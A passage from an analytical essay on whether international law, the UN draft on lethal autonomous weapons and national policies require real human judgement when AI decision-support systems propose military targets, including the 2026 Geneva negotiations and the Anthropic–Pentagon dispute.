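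The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, plans to go much further. Agent Network, one of the seven leading projects in its AI strategy memo of 9 January, is to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memo requires staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification. It does not mention human judgement over the use of force, which a separate directive covers.

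The department launched Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk. The press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network will give commanders options within seconds and "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true in that a person chooses among the options, but an agent that reduces thousands of reports to three options has already excluded nearly everything else the commander might have chosen.

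Drinkall describes a similar project called Thunderforge, a planning system meant to draft operation plans and orders and test them in automated war games, with human oversight built in. Davidovic notes that in January the Pentagon's innovation unit also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

An intelligence security official at the Pentagon who was not part of Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that staff could build their own (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official admitted that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

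The January memo may make that harder, because it calls for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. An operator who has spent months learning how one model misreads instructions may then have to start again with the next.

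## What do international law and military rules require of the operator?

The treaties that govern attacks are older than these systems and do not mention operators. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, somebody must call off the attack. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that this last duty falls only on people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel the attack.

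The commander and the planning staff clearly have these duties. The operator who sees the 87 probably has them too, since under her army's rules nobody attacks the man until she approves. If so, the law requires her to do everything feasible to verify that he is a fighter, and reading a number off a screen doesn't meet that standard when she could call a drone crew. The army might reply that she only passes on a decision made elsewhere, but then it would have to name somebody else who verified the target, and in her case nobody did.

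The word "feasible" weakens the duty. Governments generally take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer with 20 seconds for each name can truthfully say that he could do no more. But the superiors who set that limit also planned the attacks, and they could often have given him an hour.

The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not ratified the protocol. Its core rules still bind them as customary law, though governments outside the treaty dispute some of the details.

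### Does the law require a judgement about each target?

On a strict reading, international law requires the operator to know what each target is. Legal duties fall on people, not software, and under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whoever decides on an attack must verify the objectives, which is hard to do without knowing what they are. The protocol also prohibits bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military targets in it were a single one. Its drafters were thinking of area bombing, but an army that approves a whole list of names at once is doing something similar.

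On a looser reading, one judgement can cover many targets. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and a single attack may hit a column of trucks without anyone considering each truck. The law also doesn't prescribe how people must verify a target. A commander who has tested a system and limited where it operates might verify targets better with it than anyone could by looking. Roorda's account of planning relies on this reading. Russia goes further. Its delegate at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted to leave the forms of human control to each state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

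The looser reading seems closer to the treaty's wording, and no international court has chosen between the two. However, it gives little support to an army that attacks people on the basis of a score. A commander who knows that a library of radar signals is correct has in effect verified the radars, but knowing that one name in ten is wrong on average doesn't settle the doubt about any one man.

Current law requires someone to verify the target, so a human presence alone is not enough. It does not protect the operator's own judgement, because an analyst who investigated the man in March can satisfy the requirement just as well.

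### The United Nations draft

Since 2023, governments have been trying to agree on rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A group of government experts, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a draft that he revised repeatedly.

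The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Its main demand is for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it calls necessary for ensuring that the use and effects of such weapons comply with international law. It does not define the phrase, but lists measures by which states should put it into practice:

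- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning in the field.
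- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These limits resemble the conditions under which setting the criteria can count as deciding to attack. The draft would therefore accept a human decision made only at the data-input stage, with no one judging each target, as long as the people using the weapon could foresee its effects. A developer's choice of threshold would not be enough, because the person who foresees the effects must be someone responsible for the weapon's use.

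The draft also counts a weapon system as autonomous when a person sets the parameters of the target but the system finds the target. According to a United Nations transcript of the session's last day, in September, the chair made this more precise. He distinguished a group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses. Only a system that works within a category counts as autonomous on that ground. This is close to the difference between deciding to attack a particular man and deciding to attack everyone who scores above 85, although the chair was classifying weapons and did not say that either decision was good enough.

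The demand is weak because of its legal status. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the December version moved the phrase about human judgement from the part on existing law to the part specific to these weapons. That made it easier for a government to say that the law does not yet require it. Most of the measures also use the word "should". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for the requirements on testing, training and bias to become legal obligations.

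### An approve button takes the system out

The draft hardly covers decision-support systems, because its definition is limited to weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. An operator who approves a man as a target has intervened, however little she thought about it, so the system that proposed him falls outside the definition. Under the draft, states should counter automation bias, provide understandable interfaces and train people in what a system can and cannot do. This operator needs all of these measures, but they apply only to weapons within the definition.

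The definition governments adopted in September is somewhat wider. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier versions covered "functionally integrated" components. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Under the new wording, sensors and analysis software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because their output can feed into it. States might then have to review the legality of these components as they do for new weapons. Sari doubts that governments clearly intended this.

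The word "capable" also matters because, as the chair recorded, coverage depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A Patriot battery in manual mode would arguably be covered, since it can also fire automatically. Scoring software could be covered if an army connected it to a drone that could attack the people on the list by itself. If staff have to plan each strike, the software is not covered, so a government can avoid coverage simply by having a person launch each strike.

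### What happened to the draft in 2026

The United States rejected the term "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the peace organisation WILPF. A court can examine whether an operator acted in good faith, but an operator can approve a name in good faith without knowing anything about the person. Many delegations objected that the phrase would not protect civilians.

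The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for restoring a rule that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The chair had dropped that rule from the draft by August. To explain the rule, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus. An army may lawfully attack the bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

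The proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person. This would remove the hardest cases from the debate about early decisions, because no machine would be allowed to attack a person for matching a description. The ban would not help the man scored at 87, because his name goes to an operator. The Red Cross asked for a person to take part in the decision, but its proposals did not specify how much that person has to know.

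In the last week, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because governments could not agree whether it should bind them. He also softened a demand that people understand these systems, so that states would only have to ensure that the systems can be understood. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept the result, while Switzerland called it a minimum and warned against further cuts.

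IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia then forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 谭 (2026) writes that the Post also reported the deletion of demands that systems work predictably and reliably and that users take ethics into account. The two countries reportedly brought around ten lawyers each to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

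These deletions weaken both kinds of human decision. An operator makes the late decision by reviewing the target before the strike, and a commander can make the early one only if the weapon behaves predictably. A text that requires neither review nor predictability still requires human judgement in general terms, but it drops much of what would make that judgement possible.

The adopted report kept the demand for human judgement and control. When in den Bosch presented it a week later, he said that it required both and specified how people should exercise them. But Türkiye had already stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. The report therefore does not settle whose judgement is required or what it must cover, which leaves the operator's position open.

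The Express Tribune (2026) reported that all 128 parties agreed to the report on 4 September. By then, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate from the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which wants people to exercise control at the time of an attack, also considered the text a sufficient basis for a treaty.

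The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating one by 2028. Early on 21 November, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were removed within two hours. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a watered-down deal that leaves the question of binding rules unanswered.

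China welcomed the September report and supported developing rules within the convention by consensus. This commits China to very little, because Russia and the United States can block consensus on their own.

### American, British and Austrian rules

For American forces, the main text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "commanders and operators" to exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement. It is one of the few official texts that mention the operator's judgement, but a weapon can meet this requirement without anybody making sure that the operator exercises it. The directive also does not define the appropriate level, so judgement exercised at the design stage may be enough.

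American limits on autonomous weapons resemble those in the UN draft. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a system must keep to the area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

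The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, according to Scharre's annotated copy (2023). Software that only puts names on a list is not obviously a weapon system. If it were, the review it needed would depend largely on whether it counted as semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or groups of targets that "have been selected by a human operator". The software selected the man scored at 87, and the operator approved him. If the Pentagon counts her approval as a selection, the system does not need the special review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need. The directive gives developers a reason to include an approve button, but does not establish what the operator must know before she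 presses it.

The directive may soon change. 谭 reported that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update it within 90 days, but that the government had published no new version by late September. The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, according to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays Western press reports. Humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the revised doctrine reportedly foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon is considering giving up even the formal principle that the decision begins with a person. That would be a real loss if "human control" then meant only that the operator could have rejected the action.

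Britain has asked since 2022 for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence explained that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters beforehand. British policy therefore accepts a decision made at the data-input stage, but it does not specify what the parameters have to be or whether an operator has to judge anything. At the September meeting, Britain praised the consensus and wanted further work to stay within the convention and the existing laws of war.

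Austria asked for more at the same meeting. Its delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that different national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and it wanted the convention to negotiate a protocol instead of holding another round of discussions. Such a protocol could make human control an obligation rather than a policy that a government can revise in 90 days. But Austria too was talking about autonomous weapons, so even its position would not guarantee the operator of a decision-support system an hour, a second source of evidence or the right to refuse.

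### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 also concerned human involvement in the use of weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He did not rule out such weapons permanently and thought they might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, but would not let a supplier decide how it used the product.

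Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on the role of humans than their dispute suggests. Anthropic wanted to keep a person in the decision for the time being, and the Pentagon said it had no plans to remove one. Neither position limited the use of Claude in a system like Maven, where people approve the targets. Anthropic's restriction rested on the model's reliability, so it would lose its purpose once the model became reliable enough. An argument based on what the military owes a person on the target list would still apply then.

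WILPF connects the government's hostility to such restrictions with its refusal to accept "human control" in Geneva the following month. The connection is plausible, since in both cases the Pentagon insisted on deciding for itself what people have to do.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" and gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports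 that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

The Chinese wording is broader than Bessent's, because "control" suggests more than "involvement". It also contains the term that American diplomats refused in March. But neither government explained what the human has to do. Bessent's version would require a human to be present in every such decision, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name would meet that requirement.
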